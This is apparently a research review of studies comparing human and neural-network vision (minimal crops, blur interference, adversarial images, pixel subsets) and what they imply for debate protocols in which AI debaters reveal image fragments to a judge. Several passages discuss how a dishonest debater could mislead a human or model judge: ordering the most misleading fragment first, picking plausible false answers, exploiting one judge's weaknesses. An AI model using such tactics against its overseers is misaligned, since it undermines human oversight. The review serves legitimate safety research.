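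Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020) challenged this comparison in *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*. Human responses had determined where each search stopped, so the crops lay exactly at the limit of what people can recognize. A network's recognition could drop just as sharply, but on different crops.

Suppose a person can name a horse from a crop 15 samples wide but not from one 12 wide, and a network can name it from one 30 wide but not from one 24 wide. If researchers test both at 15 and 12, the person goes from success to failure while the network fails at both sizes, so the network appears to have no gap. At 30 and 24, the network goes from success to failure while the person succeeds at both. The two are equally sensitive, but the one whose responses determined the crops looks more sensitive.

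Funke and colleagues therefore repeated the search with a network, BagNet-33, in place of the participants. It can handle crops as small as 33 by 33 pixels. While the network gave the right answer a probability above 50%, they cropped or blurred the picture further and continued with whichever version scored highest. They then measured the gap between each minimal crop and its best reduction, a stricter measure than that of Ullman and colleagues, who used the worst reduction. On the pictures from the original experiment, the average gap was 99 percentage points. For the picture of glasses, the probability fell from 99.99% to 0.02%.

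The 99 points come from only three pictures, because Funke and colleagues could use nine of the original pictures and the network recognized just three of them well enough to begin the search. Funke and colleagues also found a large gap in a set of 1,000 other photographs, about 60% of which the network recognized at the start. *On the Minimal Recognizable Image Patch* (Fonaryov and Lindenbaum, 2020) reports similarly sharp drops for computational versions of minimal crops. These results undermine the claim that only people show a sharp drop.

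But they don't show that the network's drop is sharper than the human one. The human gap is a difference in the share of people who succeed, and averaging makes the drop look more gradual because people fail at slightly different points. When Casile and colleagues located the edge separately for each patient, they found a drop of 87 points. The network's gap is a difference in one network's probabilities, and such networks are often overconfident, with probabilities close to 0% or 100%.

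### Networks fail on different crops

In *Minimal Images in Deep Neural Networks*, Srivastava, Ben-Yosef and Boix (2019) tested three well-known neural networks from the mid-2010s on every square crop of a given size from 500 photographs. They then moved each crop by one pixel, or trimmed two pixels from its width and height, and checked whether the network's answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

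These changes were far smaller than the 20% reductions in the human experiment. Even so, at least one way of trimming two pixels flipped ResNet's answer for nearly 8% of crops whose width was a fifth of the photograph's shorter side. ResNet was the most fragile of the three networks. For about one crop in 250, every way of trimming flipped the answer, and these crops are the closest counterpart to human minimal crops. Srivastava and colleagues found that training a smaller network on crops made such flips less common, but many remained.

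When networks and people were tested on six of the original pictures with crops of the same size, each picture had an average of 13.4 minimal crops for networks and 5.3 for people. In every picture, the area shared by the two sets was less than 6% of the total area they covered. People's minimal crops centered on meaningful parts, such as an eagle's head or wing, while the networks' contained mostly background.

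Srivastava and colleagues then showed people 40 pairs of nearly identical crops. A network had classified one crop in each pair correctly and the other incorrectly. Participants chose from ten categories, and different groups saw the two crops in each pair. Their success rates differed by 14.5 percentage points on average, while the network's confidence differed by 56. The two numbers measure different things, but people clearly had much less trouble with these crops than the network did.

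This suggests that *transfer*, the degree to which evidence selected to mislead one judge also misleads another, may be low. An adversary who searched for crops that confuse one of these networks would mostly find crops that people can read equally well before and after the change. It also seems likely that evidence selected to mislead people would not mislead the network, since covering the eagle's head would remove what people use but might leave the network plenty of familiar background. A debater who uncovers fixed squares can't shift a fragment by one pixel but still has a huge number of masks to choose from.

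### Hands, objects and kitchens

*What can human minimal videos tell us about dynamic recognition models?* (2021) describes a similar experiment with short video clips of rowing. Human recognition fell by 63 points on average when the clips lost part of the picture, and by 68 points when they were reduced in time. A neural network that classified ordinary clips very well showed much smaller drops.

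In *Human–AI Divergence in Ego-Centric Action Recognition under Spatial and Spatiotemporal Manipulations*, Rahmaniboldaji, Rybansky and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger study using 36 clips of kitchen work, filmed from the viewpoint of the person doing it. More than 3,000 people (4,360 according to the methods section) viewed crops of the clips and typed up to three words to describe the action and the object. The researchers kept cropping toward the four corners as long as at least half of the participants recognized the action. They then tested one video model, Side4Video, on the same crops.

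Here are the recognition gaps, in percentage points, for seven of the fourteen actions. A negative number means the model's confidence in the right answer rose when the crop got smaller.

| Action | People | Video model |
|---|---|---|
| Close | 42.9 | −2.3 |
| Serve | 42.9 | 0.0 |
| Take | 39.0 | 15.1 |
| Open | 38.1 | 5.4 |
| Put | 35.5 | −1.1 |
| Wash | 31.6 | 3.1 |
| Turn on | 31.1 | 19.4 |

Across all pairs of crops, the average gap was 37.3 points for people and −3.7 for the model. Rahmaniboldaji and colleagues describe the model's gaps as predominantly negative, but only two of the fourteen actions have a negative gap, and the unweighted average of the fourteen is +3.8. A weighted average couldn't be −3.7 either, because the lowest gap is −2.3, so the overall average must cover different pairs, or one of the signs is wrong. Either way, the model's average change was close to zero and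 the human drop was large.

Part of this contrast comes from the method. People's responses determined every crop, so Funke and colleagues' objection applies here too. The gaps also measure different things, a fall in the share of correct answers for people and a fall in confidence in the right verb for the model. To make the two comparable, the researchers set a separate confidence threshold for each action, so that the model counted as recognizing the same share of minimal crops as people did. For one action, the threshold was only about 15%, and confidence that starts that low can't fall by 40 points. The gap of zero for "serve", with almost no variation between clips, probably means that the model's confidence was already very low.

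Rahmaniboldaji and colleagues measured how much of the active hand, the handled object and the surrounding objects remained visible at each step of cropping. When people went from right to wrong, the crop had lost an average of 24% of the handled object visible in the full clip. When the model went from right to wrong, the crop had lost 14.4%, but it had lost almost as much, 13.7%, when the model succeeded. Losing the handled object therefore didn't explain the model's failures, which tended to come when the surroundings, movement and color of the scene disappeared together.

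People and the model responded differently to crops of a clip of somebody putting something down. When a crop kept most of the hand and object but removed 96% of the surrounding objects, people still recognized the action, but the model changed its answer to "close". The model was still right when another crop kept 79% of the surroundings but only 3% of the object and 0.6% of the hand. In a different clip of the same action, the model's confidence in the right answer rose from 39% to 56% when a minimal crop was reduced to one that people couldn't recognize, which showed less than 2% of the handled object.

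The model went from wrong to right 257 times as the crops got smaller, and from right to wrong 866 times. People had no equivalent chance to recover, because the researchers stopped cropping once fewer than half of the participants recognized the action. In a pilot test, people rarely recovered after such a failure.

An adversary would therefore have to choose different fragments for people than for the model. Covering the hand and the object would be enough to stop people from recognizing the action. A better way to mislead the model might be to show part of a kitchen that usually goes with another action, such as a sink when nobody is washing anything. Rahmaniboldaji and colleagues didn't try this, and when the model's confidence rose in their example, its answer was correct. They also tested only one video model, trained on kitchen clips, so a vision-language model with broader training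 might rely less on the surroundings.

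## How a misleading first glimpse delays recognition

A judge who sees fragments one after another may form an idea of the picture from the first one. Experiments with blurred pictures suggest that this can make the picture harder to recognize later. People who have already seen a very poor version of a picture need a clearer version to name it than people who haven't, an effect psychologists call *perceptual interference*.

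### Pictures coming into focus

The best-known demonstration is *Interference in Visual Recognition*, by Bruner and Potter (1964). They projected eight color slides of ordinary subjects, such as a dog on grass, a fire hydrant and a highway interchange seen from the air. Each slide started at one of three levels of blur and came into focus over 13, 35 or 122 seconds. The projector stopped at a set point where the picture was still too blurry for most people to recognize, and participants reported what they saw.

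Rohrlich, Huang and colleagues (2020) report in *Object Recognition’s Garden Path* that the more blurred a picture was at the start, the fewer people could name it at the end. Longer exposure to the blur also delayed recognition. According to *Perception*, a chapter written for intelligence analysts, people who looked at a blurred picture for longer needed it to be clearer before they recognized it.

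Bruner and Potter also tested the reverse order. *Object identification in preschool children and adults* (Bernstein, Loftus and Meltzoff, 2005) describes how some people watched pictures go from extreme to moderate blur while others watched them go from moderate to extreme. The people whose pictures became clearer were far worse at recognizing them, although both groups saw the same range of blur.

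Rohrlich and colleagues repeated the main experiment with 30 line drawings on paper. Forty students had 15 seconds to look at each version of a drawing and write down a guess. Some drawings appeared only in their clearest version, which was still slightly blurred, and others went through up to five versions, from blurriest to clearest. When students had seen no earlier version, they named 26% of drawings at the strongest blur and 39%, 55%, 75% and 79% at successively weaker levels. With one exception, starting from a blurrier version lowered the percentage named at every later level.

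### Why early blur might get in the way

Bruner and Potter thought people guess what a blurred picture shows and keep that guess until something plainly contradicts it. As the picture sharpens, each small change fits the guess well enough, so the contradiction comes late.

Other researchers proposed that several interpretations compete. In their account, the blurred picture activates some false ones, which are still active when the clearer picture arrives and so delay recognition of the true one.

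Rohrlich and colleagues argue that the error occurs earlier, when people group the parts of the picture. They cite a 1964 study by Davison that used a photograph of a black puppy with a dark shadow underneath. Some viewers took the shadow for part of the animal and guessed a bull, a hog or a grand piano. Giving up "bull" wouldn't help these viewers much, because they would still be trying to identify a body that is far too big. In the line drawings, students often saw two suitcases as a camera, with the small suitcase as the lens, and two cars as an insect.

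Each explanation predicts a different remedy:

| Explanation | What should shorten the delay |
|---|---|
| People cling to a wrong guess | Telling them that the guess is wrong |
| Rival interpretations compete | A pause or another task, while the false ones fade |
| The first grouping blocks the correct one | Degrading the picture in a way that gives it no strong overall shape |

Snodgrass and Hirshman (1991) found little support for the wrong-guess explanation. When they told participants after every view whether they were right, the delay did not shrink significantly. Similarly, Rohrlich and colleagues found that students went on to name a drawing about as often after a wrong guess (44%) as after writing nothing (43%). Students who wrote nothing may still have had an idea in mind, though.

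The evidence on competing interpretations is mixed. Snodgrass and Hirshman found less delay when participants did a small sum between views. Later studies found that the delay disappeared after a very simple task (Luo and Snodgrass, 1994) or a very short blank screen (Schulkind, 2000). But all of these studies used pictures with pieces missing. When Rohrlich and colleagues showed up to seven other drawings between two blurred versions of the same object, a gap of up to 105 seconds, the delay remained.

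The long delay could come from a reminder rather than a lasting error in grouping. The students had to check their last answer on the answer sheet before they turned to the next version, so someone who had written "camera" would have read that word again just before seeing the suitcases.

### Blur against missing pieces

The best support for the grouping explanation comes from two experiments that used the same procedure but damaged the images in different ways. In both, 24 students saw colored drawings of objects (converted to grey for the blurred versions) for three seconds at a time and typed a guess after each view. They saw up to seven versions of each drawing, from most to least damaged.

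In one experiment with blurred drawings, students who had seen no earlier version named between 19% and 73% of the objects, depending on the blur. Students again named fewer objects when they had first seen a blurrier version.

In the other experiment the program divided each drawing into small squares and uncovered some of them at random. The worst version showed 10% of the squares that contained part of the object, and the best showed 30%. Squares stayed visible once they had appeared. Here first-view scores ran from 11% to 65%, and earlier views made no significant difference. The gap between the two experiments was much too large to be chance. (The fragment results did lean slightly toward a delay, so Rohrlich and colleagues don't rule one out.)

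The researchers suggest that a blurred picture keeps a smooth overall shape, which people can easily group in the wrong way, while scattered squares show sharp detail but no overall shape, so people have little to misinterpret. A third kind of damage, in which coarse black squares replaced the drawing, delayed recognition less than blur did but more than scattered squares did.

Rohrlich and colleagues suggest another explanation for the contrast. Opening a new square changes one part of the picture completely, which may be easier to use than the small changes everywhere when a blurred picture sharpens. They also tried to cause more grouping errors by showing several copies of an object side by side. This made the objects harder to name but did not increase the delay. Only 11% of the wrong first answers got the number of objects wrong, so the pictures probably failed to produce the intended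 errors. The grouping explanation fits the results better than its rivals do, but none of these experiments showed that changing the number of grouping errors changes the delay.

Blurred drawings slowed later recognition even when they appeared for only a tenth of a second. When a scrambled pattern followed each drawing, the delay was no longer statistically significant. Rohrlich and colleagues take this as a sign that the pattern interrupts signals from higher areas of the brain. But the difference between the versions with and without the pattern wasn't significant either, so the evidence for this explanation is weak.

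### Two early objections

In *Perception as hypothesis testing*, Salthouse and Danziger (1978) doubted that the effect existed. They covered line drawings with a grid of paper strips and tested people on a version of each with 17.8% of the page showing. For some drawings, people had already seen three or six versions with less showing.

Their second experiment gave opposite answers depending on how they counted:

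| Versions seen, including the test version | Named by the test version | Named on the test version, out of those not named earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Seven | 64.7% | 11.4% |
| Four | 66.0% | 26.8% |
| One | 54.2% | 54.2% |

The middle column, which counts every drawing, shows no harm from earlier views. The other two experiments also found slightly higher scores with more earlier views. The right-hand column seems to show large harm only because it leaves out the drawings people had already named. For every 100 drawings that people saw in seven versions, they had named about 60 before the test version, and they then named about 5 of the other 40. Those 40 were the hard drawings, while people who saw only the test version still had all the easy ones to name.

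This is a good warning about conditional scores, but it doesn't account for the results with blur. Rohrlich and colleagues found the delay even though they counted all the drawings and, in their first experiment, gave credit when a student named an object correctly and later changed the answer.

It is also unclear whether Salthouse and Danziger's pictures could have shown the effect. Salthouse and Danziger removed pieces of each drawing instead of blurring it, and they made each mask separately, so a new version could reveal parts that the previous one had hidden. People who saw seven versions had therefore seen more of the drawing in total, and any harm from a bad first impression would have had to outweigh that advantage.

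*The Role of Cognitive Factors in the Recognition of Ambiguous Visual Stimuli* (Frederiksen, 1965) found that people who made many guesses while a picture was still very blurred were more likely to recognize it early. This is an objection to the wrong-guess explanation, because if wrong guesses get in the way, one might expect these people to be less likely to recognize the picture early.

Frederiksen, however, compared different people. Those who were good at combining scattered parts into one image also tended to guess a lot and to recognize pictures early. Such a person could lose time to a wrong guess and still recognize the picture sooner than someone who rarely has any idea what it shows. The finding makes it hard to believe that guessing does much harm, but it doesn't show whether early blur does.

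### Children and adults

Bernstein and colleagues showed 48 children aged three to five and 16 adults line drawings that became clearer over 30 steps, starting either from the worst version or from about halfway. The drawings were degraded in one of four ways: blur, random noise, shrinking, or a crop that grew outward from the center. On average, people first named a picture at a clearer stage when they had started from the worst version than when they had started halfway. This was true in all four age groups and for all four kinds of degradation.

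The effect decreased with age for blur and cropping, but not for noise and shrinking. Three-year-olds offered the fewest wrong guesses, about 6 across all 48 pictures, compared with nearly 12 for five-year-olds. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that wrong guesses cause the delay, unless the youngest children left most of theirs unspoken.

The timing makes the result less convincing. To keep the total viewing time equal, Bernstein and colleagues showed each step for 0.6 seconds in the long series and 1.2 seconds in the short one. If someone takes 1.2 seconds to press the key after recognizing a picture, the picture moves on by two steps in the long series but only one in the short series. That difference would look like interference even if the early blur had no effect. People also had twice as long to study each step in the short series. Bernstein and colleagues recommend repeating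 the experiment with equal time for each step.

A second experiment compared pictures that became clearer with pictures that started clear and became less clear. Children said they could still see the known object at a stage where they couldn't yet name a similar unknown one. Adults showed no difference. Several adults said they had tried to answer as if they didn't know what the object was, so the results may reflect how people report what they see more than how they recognize it.

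The evidence for a delay is fairly strong when the early versions are blurred. Several groups have found it since the 1940s, using slides, paper and screens, and it remains under better scoring methods. The evidence is much less certain when the early versions have missing pieces. Some experiments found a delay that a short break removed, others found none, and the experiments with growing crops have the timing problem.

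### The order of fragments in a debate

In a debate that uncovers one square at a time, the party that goes first may be able to influence how the judge interprets later squares. Suppose the party arguing for the dog goes first and shows the place where the cat's back meets the edge of the flowerbed, which looks to the judge like a muzzle. When the other party uncovers the tip of an ear, the judge may take it for a dog's ear. In the laboratory the picture kept getting clearer, so people who were slow to recognize it often did so eventually. But a debate stops after a few squares, and a judge who needed two more will give the wrong answer.

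This is an inference, because none of these experiments had an adversary who chose the order, and the versions nearly always went steadily from worse to better. The closest match to a debate is Rohrlich and colleagues' experiment with random squares, which found no significant delay. But random squares rarely form a convincing false shape, which seems to be what causes the delay. An adversary would look for the few squares that form one, so this result may be weak evidence about chosen squares.

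Heuer (1981), in *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception*, drew a similar lesson for military deception, partly from Bruner and Potter. Heuer thought it far easier to reinforce what a target already believes than to change it. He advised a deceiver who must change the target's mind to begin with strong, obvious evidence for the false conclusion and follow it quickly with more, because the target may ignore or forget smaller hints that come before the best evidence. For a debater with four squares, this would mean showing the most misleading one first. Heuer based the advice on laboratory findings and historical cases but did not test it.

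Going first could help an honest debater just as much, since a judge who has already recognized the cat in an image may be harder to convince that it shows something else. A dishonest consultant faces no opponent who could go first and gain this advantage instead. Later experiments on pixel debates compare debaters who go first and second, but they use a neural network as the judge.

*Perception* advises analysts to suspend judgment for as long as possible while information comes in. If the grouping explanation is right, that may not protect a judge much, because the false shape forms whether or not the judge commits to an answer. Showing all the squares together at the end of the debate would remove the first glimpse. A network that scores only the final mask already receives all the squares at once, so their order doesn't affect its answer. A comparison with people would therefore have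 to fix the order or vary it deliberately.

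## Whether images altered to fool machines also mislead people

A programmer can make a neural network label a photograph of a vase as a cat by changing the pixels so slightly that most people wouldn't notice. Researchers call the altered image an *adversarial image* and the change a *perturbation*. Experiments with these images are only indirectly relevant to sparse-evidence debate, where a debater selects true parts of a picture and never alters them. The experiments test whether images altered to fool a network also mislead people. If they do, a debater who practiced against a model judge might become better at misleading people too.

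To make such an image, a program works out how a small change to each pixel would affect the probability that the network gives to "cat". It then nudges all the pixels in the direction that raises this probability, and repeats. A common rule limits how far any color value can move from the original, on a scale from 0 to 255:

maximize P(cat | altered picture), with no color value changing by more than ε

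Networks can fail even when ε is 2.

### A glimpse of a cat

Nobody can do this calculation for a human brain, so in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) calculated perturbations that fooled ten networks at once and hoped they would also fool people. They gave each network an extra first layer that blurred the picture roughly as the eye does.

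The 38 participants judged photographs from three groups: cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, and broccoli and cabbage. Each photograph appeared for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by ten high-contrast random patterns of 20 milliseconds each, and the participant chose between the group's two options. With ε at 32, people could notice the perturbation but, given enough time, would generally still see the original object.

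Any noise makes a picture harder to recognize, so Elsayed and colleagues also showed photographs with the perturbation flipped upside down. This kept the amount of noise the same but broke its alignment with the picture. On two networks that weren't used to make the images, the upright perturbations succeeded 57% to 89% of the time, while the flipped ones changed fewer than 1.5% of answers.

People also made more mistakes when the perturbation was upright. The difference was clear for pets and vegetables and borderline for spiders and snakes. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, describe what appears to be the same experiment, with the same number of participants in each group. They put the increase in errors over the flipped version at 4 to 9 percentage points. Compared with unaltered photographs,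 accuracy fell by less than 10%, according to Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*

In another test, both answer choices were wrong. People might see an airplane that the program had altered toward "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". They chose the targeted answer more than half the time in all three groups, so the perturbation must have done more than hide the object. The bias was significant among quick answers but not among the slowest third.

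Elsayed and colleagues concluded that their images did not fool people who had unlimited time. But their evidence was thin, mostly their own viewing of the images and an email survey of 13 participants. Veerabadran and colleagues later ran the test with cats and dogs without a time limit, and people still got 13.5% wrong with the upright perturbation and 8.9% with the flipped one. They suggest that the upright perturbation may have obscured parts of the animal that people needed to see. If so, the effect resembles what a debater can do by leaving important squares covered, and extra viewing time wouldn't remove it.

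### Two almost identical pictures

In their main experiments, Veerabadran and colleagues let people look at two altered versions of the same photograph side by side for as long as they wanted. The researchers asked, for example, which of two pictures of an omelette looked more like a cat. Nearly 400 people took part in each of three experiments, with ε between 2 and 16.

| What people compared | How far above 50% they chose the predicted picture |
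|---|---|
| A picture made more typical of its own class, and one made less typical | 3 to 5 points |
| A picture pushed toward a wrong class, and one with the same perturbation mirrored | 5 to 7 points |
| Pictures pushed toward two different wrong classes | 5 to 7 points |

(The ranges are 95% confidence intervals for the average over all four sizes of perturbation.)

The last experiment is the most convincing because people saw the same pair of pictures under two different questions, and their choices shifted with the question. In the other experiments, they could have picked whichever picture looked sharper or more distorted. When ε was 2, people chose the predicted picture 52% of the time, while a network that wasn't used to make the images chose it 85.3% of the time.

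A result of 52% would occur if the perturbation decided 4 choices in every 100 and people guessed on the other 96, getting 48 of those right by luck, so it falls far short of showing a false belief. Two of the researchers, Elsayed and Mozer (2024), explain in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* that participants typically felt their choices were arbitrary and still saw the original object clearly. When people had to say what a single altered picture showed, they made few errors even with ε at 16.

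A weak signal can affect a judge's answers when the judge has nothing better to go on. A judge who sees only four patches of fur might choose "dog" because of a faint resemblance, so even accuracy below chance wouldn't show that the judge believed the answers.

### Do people see what machines see?

A program can generate an adversarial image without starting from a photograph. The result is a pattern, such as a set of colored stripes, that a network confidently labels as a familiar object. The researchers who made a well-known set of these patterns described some of them as totally unrecognizable to people.

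Zhou and Firestone (2019) challenged that description in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*. In most of their eight experiments, they told people that a machine had given surprising answers to some pictures and asked them to guess those answers. Most participants matched the machine more often than chance.

Dujmović and colleagues objected to this way of counting. A blindfolded person who picked one of 48 labels at random for each of 48 pictures would match the machine once on average. Zhou and Firestone's method counted everyone with two or more matches as agreeing with the machine, along with half of those who had exactly one. About 26% of blindfolded people would get two or more matches and 37% exactly one, so the method would give about 45% agreement by chance.

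Dujmović and colleagues therefore calculated how often the average participant matched the machine:

| Pictures and answer options | Participants above chance | Average agreement | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns: machine's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Patterns: machine's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Patterns: 48 labels, guess the machine's answer | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
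| Patterns: 48 labels, "What is this?" | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Static like that on an old television: match one of eight pictures to a label | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits: choose another digit | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a small altered patch: two labels | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| Objects with an altered surface: two labels | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

The averages are all above chance, so Zhou and Firestone were right that the agreement is real. But when people chose from 48 labels, they disagreed with the network on about nine pictures in ten, and none of the 335 participants matched it on at least half of them. A few pictures accounted for much of the agreement, including one that the network labeled "chainlink fence" and that looked like a chainlink fence.

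### How answer options create agreement

One of the patterns was a glowing orange curve that the network called a volcano. If none of the other options are orange or curved, "volcano" is the obvious answer, even for somebody who sees no volcano. Dujmović and colleagues replaced the random options with "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", which share the same feature. They did this for ten patterns, with four options each. On average, people agreed with the network 49.8% of the time with random options and 28.5% with similar ones, when guessing would give 25%.

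How often people agreed with the network also depended on which pictures they saw. The same program made several patterns for each label, and the network classified them all with equal confidence. People matched the network's answers well above chance on the patterns that most resembled the labeled object, and below chance on those that least resembled it. With a new set of noise patterns, they performed at chance.

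In their last experiment, Dujmović and colleagues used patterns that at least nine out of ten networks labeled the same way. With similar options, people chose the networks' label less often than chance. This is weaker evidence against agreement than it seems, because the researchers based the rival options on names that other people had suggested for the patterns, so it isn't surprising that participants preferred them. But the networks had chosen their labels from 1,000 possibilities, so they must have relied on something that people ignored or couldn't see.

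The two teams disagree less about the data than about what it means. Zhou and Firestone accept that people probably couldn't name most of these patterns without a list. They compare the task to seeing a cloud that looks like a dog, which nobody takes for an actual dog. People distinguish between looking like something and appearing to actually be it, but a forced choice records both as the same answer.

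In a debate, the same judge could look gullible or careful depending on the rival answers. Many people shown brown fur and a collar from a photograph of a cat may choose "dog" over "cat", but hardly any will choose "ship" over "cat". A debater who could choose which false answer to defend would pick the one that shares the most visible features with the correct answer. The airplane test is an extreme case because every option was wrong.

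### Steering people with better networks

Most of the networks in these early experiments were easy to fool with tiny changes to an image. *Adversarial training* makes a network more robust by teaching it to label adversarial images correctly. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used networks trained this way to alter photographs of animals. People saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose which of nine kinds of animal it showed.

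At the main level of change that Gaziv and colleagues tested, people chose the program's target animal about 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Spread evenly, the change would have moved each color value by about 20 levels out of 255. Changes of the same overall size made with an ordinary network didn't steer people toward the target, and neither did blending in a real photograph of the target animal. When the program altered images only to steer people away from the correct answer, about 90% of their answers were wrong. That disruption hardly changed when the viewing time varied between 100 and 800 milliseconds, so brief viewing can't explain it.

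These results are far larger than the few points in the earlier experiments, which suggests that the choice of network matters a great deal. However, better networks won't necessarily produce attacks that work better on people. According to *Adversarial Alignment* (2023), as networks became more accurate on ordinary photographs, fooling them took larger changes, but those changes were less closely matched to the features that people use.

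It is also unclear how many of the wrong answers were mistakes. If a program adds enough cat features to a photograph of a dog, "cat" becomes a reasonable answer. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) ran a small test with people on images that had fooled their best network. They estimate that human accuracy on attacked images would level off near 90%, because some of the images no longer fit their original labels. Selected fragments avoid this problem because the answer can still be checked against the original photograph.

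An adversary might do even better with a model of one particular person. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, generated ambiguous handwritten digits, such as one between a 3 and a 7, and collected 116,715 answers from 246 people. They then had 18 more people each judge about 500 digits in a laboratory, adjusted a network to each person's answers, and generated new digits intended to make one person in a pair see a 3 and the other a 7.

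The two people split between the two intended digits only 3 percentage points more often than with the general set. But when they split, each gave the answer intended for them 12 percentage points more often. The digits were ambiguous by design, so neither answer was an error. Still, the experiment suggests that a fairly short record of someone's judgments can help an adversary target that person.

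In *Visual Persuasion*, Cherep and colleagues (2026) tried to influence preferences instead. They repeatedly edited pictures of products, houses, hotels and job candidates to make a vision-language model choose them. The edits were easy to see, such as warm lighting in a hotel or business clothes on a candidate. In tests with 154 people, the original versions won about 30% of their comparisons and the final versions won 62% to 68%.

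Most of that gain came from the first edit, before any optimization against the model. Images edited once, following an instruction such as making the product more appealing, won 56% to 62% of comparisons. Later rounds changed this by −1 to +13 points, depending on the method, and the improvement was statistically significant for only one of the three methods. People and models may simply favor some of the same features in a picture. Without the single edit as a baseline, the whole rise from 30% could look like successful transfer.

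### Finding one network's weak points

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, give reason to doubt that even adversarially trained networks classify images as people do. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures that two of these networks labeled differently. For example, one might confidently label a picture a lion while the other labeled it a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with no time limit.

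People largely agreed with one another. The majority answer of the other participants predicted an individual's answer about 86% of the time, but each of the four networks did so only 48.6% to 51.3% of the time. The average for the four had to be 50%, because one network in each pair matched the person's answer and the other did not, so the informative result is that no network did much better than the others. If one had classified the pictures as people do, it would have scored about as well as the human majority. The networks did no better on pictures that all ten viewers had labeled the same way.

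However, the same four networks matched people's answers 64.6% to 72.0% of the time on pictures designed to make two other networks disagree. Much of the mismatch therefore came from the search, which had found weaknesses specific to the networks under attack. This doesn't contradict Gaziv and colleagues, because a network can respond to many of the same features as people and still have weaknesses that people don't share.

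A debater trained against a single frozen judge is likely to find that judge's weaknesses in the same way. It wouldn't need to alter the image, because networks can also be confident about small subsets of real pixels. Some of those fragments would probably mislead people too, but the success rate against the model is weak evidence of how many. Very small alterations shift people's choices by only a few percentage points, and even that effect can depend on how long people look and which answers they may give. To measure the effect of chosen fragments, researchers would have to show the same ones to people and to the model. As with minimal crops, choosing the fragments by searching against only people or only the model would make whichever was searched against look more sensitive.

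## What happens when a machine chooses the evidence

Two studies came close to this test using unaltered evidence. In one, software picked pixels that kept an image classifier confident. In the other, it picked sentences from a passage that swayed a model's answers to questions about it. Both teams then showed such fragments to people, and the sentences influenced them much more than the pixels did.

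### Removing pixels while a network stays confident

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, measured how little of a picture a network needs. They mainly used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs (32 by 32 pixels) in ten classes, such as airplanes, ships and birds. For each picture, their program noted the network's answer and then removed pixels one at a time:

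1. Cover one pixel with a neutral color, check how confident the network still is in its original answer, and uncover the pixel again. Do this for every visible pixel.
2. Permanently cover the pixel that the network missed least.
3. Repeat until no pixels are left.

The order of removal ranks the pixels, and keeping the last 5% leaves about 51 of the 1,024. The program can also work back up the ranking, uncovering pixels until the network is confident again. The result is a *sufficient input subset*, a small set of pixels *S* for which

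P(original answer | only *S* visible) ≥ τ

where τ is a chosen level of confidence. With τ at 99%, the three networks needed 2.2% to 2.5% of the pixels on average, or about 22 to 26.

This procedure takes about half a million runs of the network for a tiny picture and about four billion for a full-size photograph. For large photographs, Carter and colleagues therefore estimated the effect of all the pixels at once, with a calculation like the one used to make adversarial images, and covered 100 pixels at a time. One network reached 90% confidence with an average of 9% of the photograph uncovered. The uncovered pixels often lay outside the object. For a pizza, they showed mostly the edge of the plate and the table, and for a giant panda, they included bamboo.

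Here is how often the networks classified the tiny pictures correctly:

| Network | Whole picture | Chosen 5% of pixels | Random 5% of pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 10.0% |
| ResNet18 | 95.2% | 94.8% | 10.1% |
| VGG16 | 93.7% | 93.3% | 10.0% |

The program kept whichever pixels preserved the network's original answer, so accuracy on those pixels was bound to stay close to accuracy on whole pictures. The comparison with random pixels is more informative. With the same number of true pixels, the network scored about 95% when the program chose them to preserve its answer, but fell to the level of guessing when the program picked them at random.

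### Four people look at the same kind of pixels

Carter and colleagues asked four volunteers to classify 100 pictures, ten from each class, that the networks had classified correctly with at least 99% confidence. The volunteers saw all the pictures with 5% of the pixels, then with 30%, then with 50%.

| Pixels visible | People's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 5% | 19.2% |
| 30% | 40.0% |
| 50% | 68.2% |

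Guessing would give 10%, and an earlier estimate puts human accuracy on whole pictures at about 94%. Carter and colleagues suggest that color helped people beat guessing when they saw only 5% of the pixels, since a patch of blue could come from a picture of an airplane, a ship or a bird. Accuracy rose closely with the number of pixels (R² = 0.94), but three sizes are too few to show much about the shape of the curve. People also saw the same pictures in every round, so memories of earlier rounds could have helped or hurt them.

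Evidence that makes a model confident can therefore be nearly meaningless to people. But the program chose these pixels to keep a network confident in a correct answer, not to mislead people, so the experiment doesn't estimate how people would do against pixels chosen to fool them. It also didn't test people on random pixels, so we can't tell whether they scored 19.2% because the program chose pixels that are useless to people or because nobody can do much with 51 scattered pixels.

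The pixels weren't much use to other networks either. When Carter and colleagues gave one ResNet18's chosen pixels to other networks trained on whole pictures, accuracy fell from 94.8% to between 25.8% and 29.2%. The lowest score came from another ResNet18, which differed only in its random starting point. People scored 19.2%, not far below that, but the comparison is rough because they saw different pictures, with pixels chosen for earlier versions of the networks. The main gap in accuracy seems to be between the network used to choose the pixels and both the other networks and people.

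The networks needed fewer pixels to be confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones. The wrong answers were for pictures that the networks got wrong even when they saw every pixel, so this doesn't show how few pixels could turn a right answer into a wrong one. Averaging the answers of several networks increased the number of pixels needed, so a judge made of several models might be harder for an adversary to exploit than any one of them.

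### When the choice of pixels gives away the answer

Carter and colleagues also trained new networks on only the chosen 5% of pixels. These networks scored between 92% and 95% on the chosen pixels of new pictures. Carter and colleagues conclude that the pixels carry real patterns found throughout the collection.

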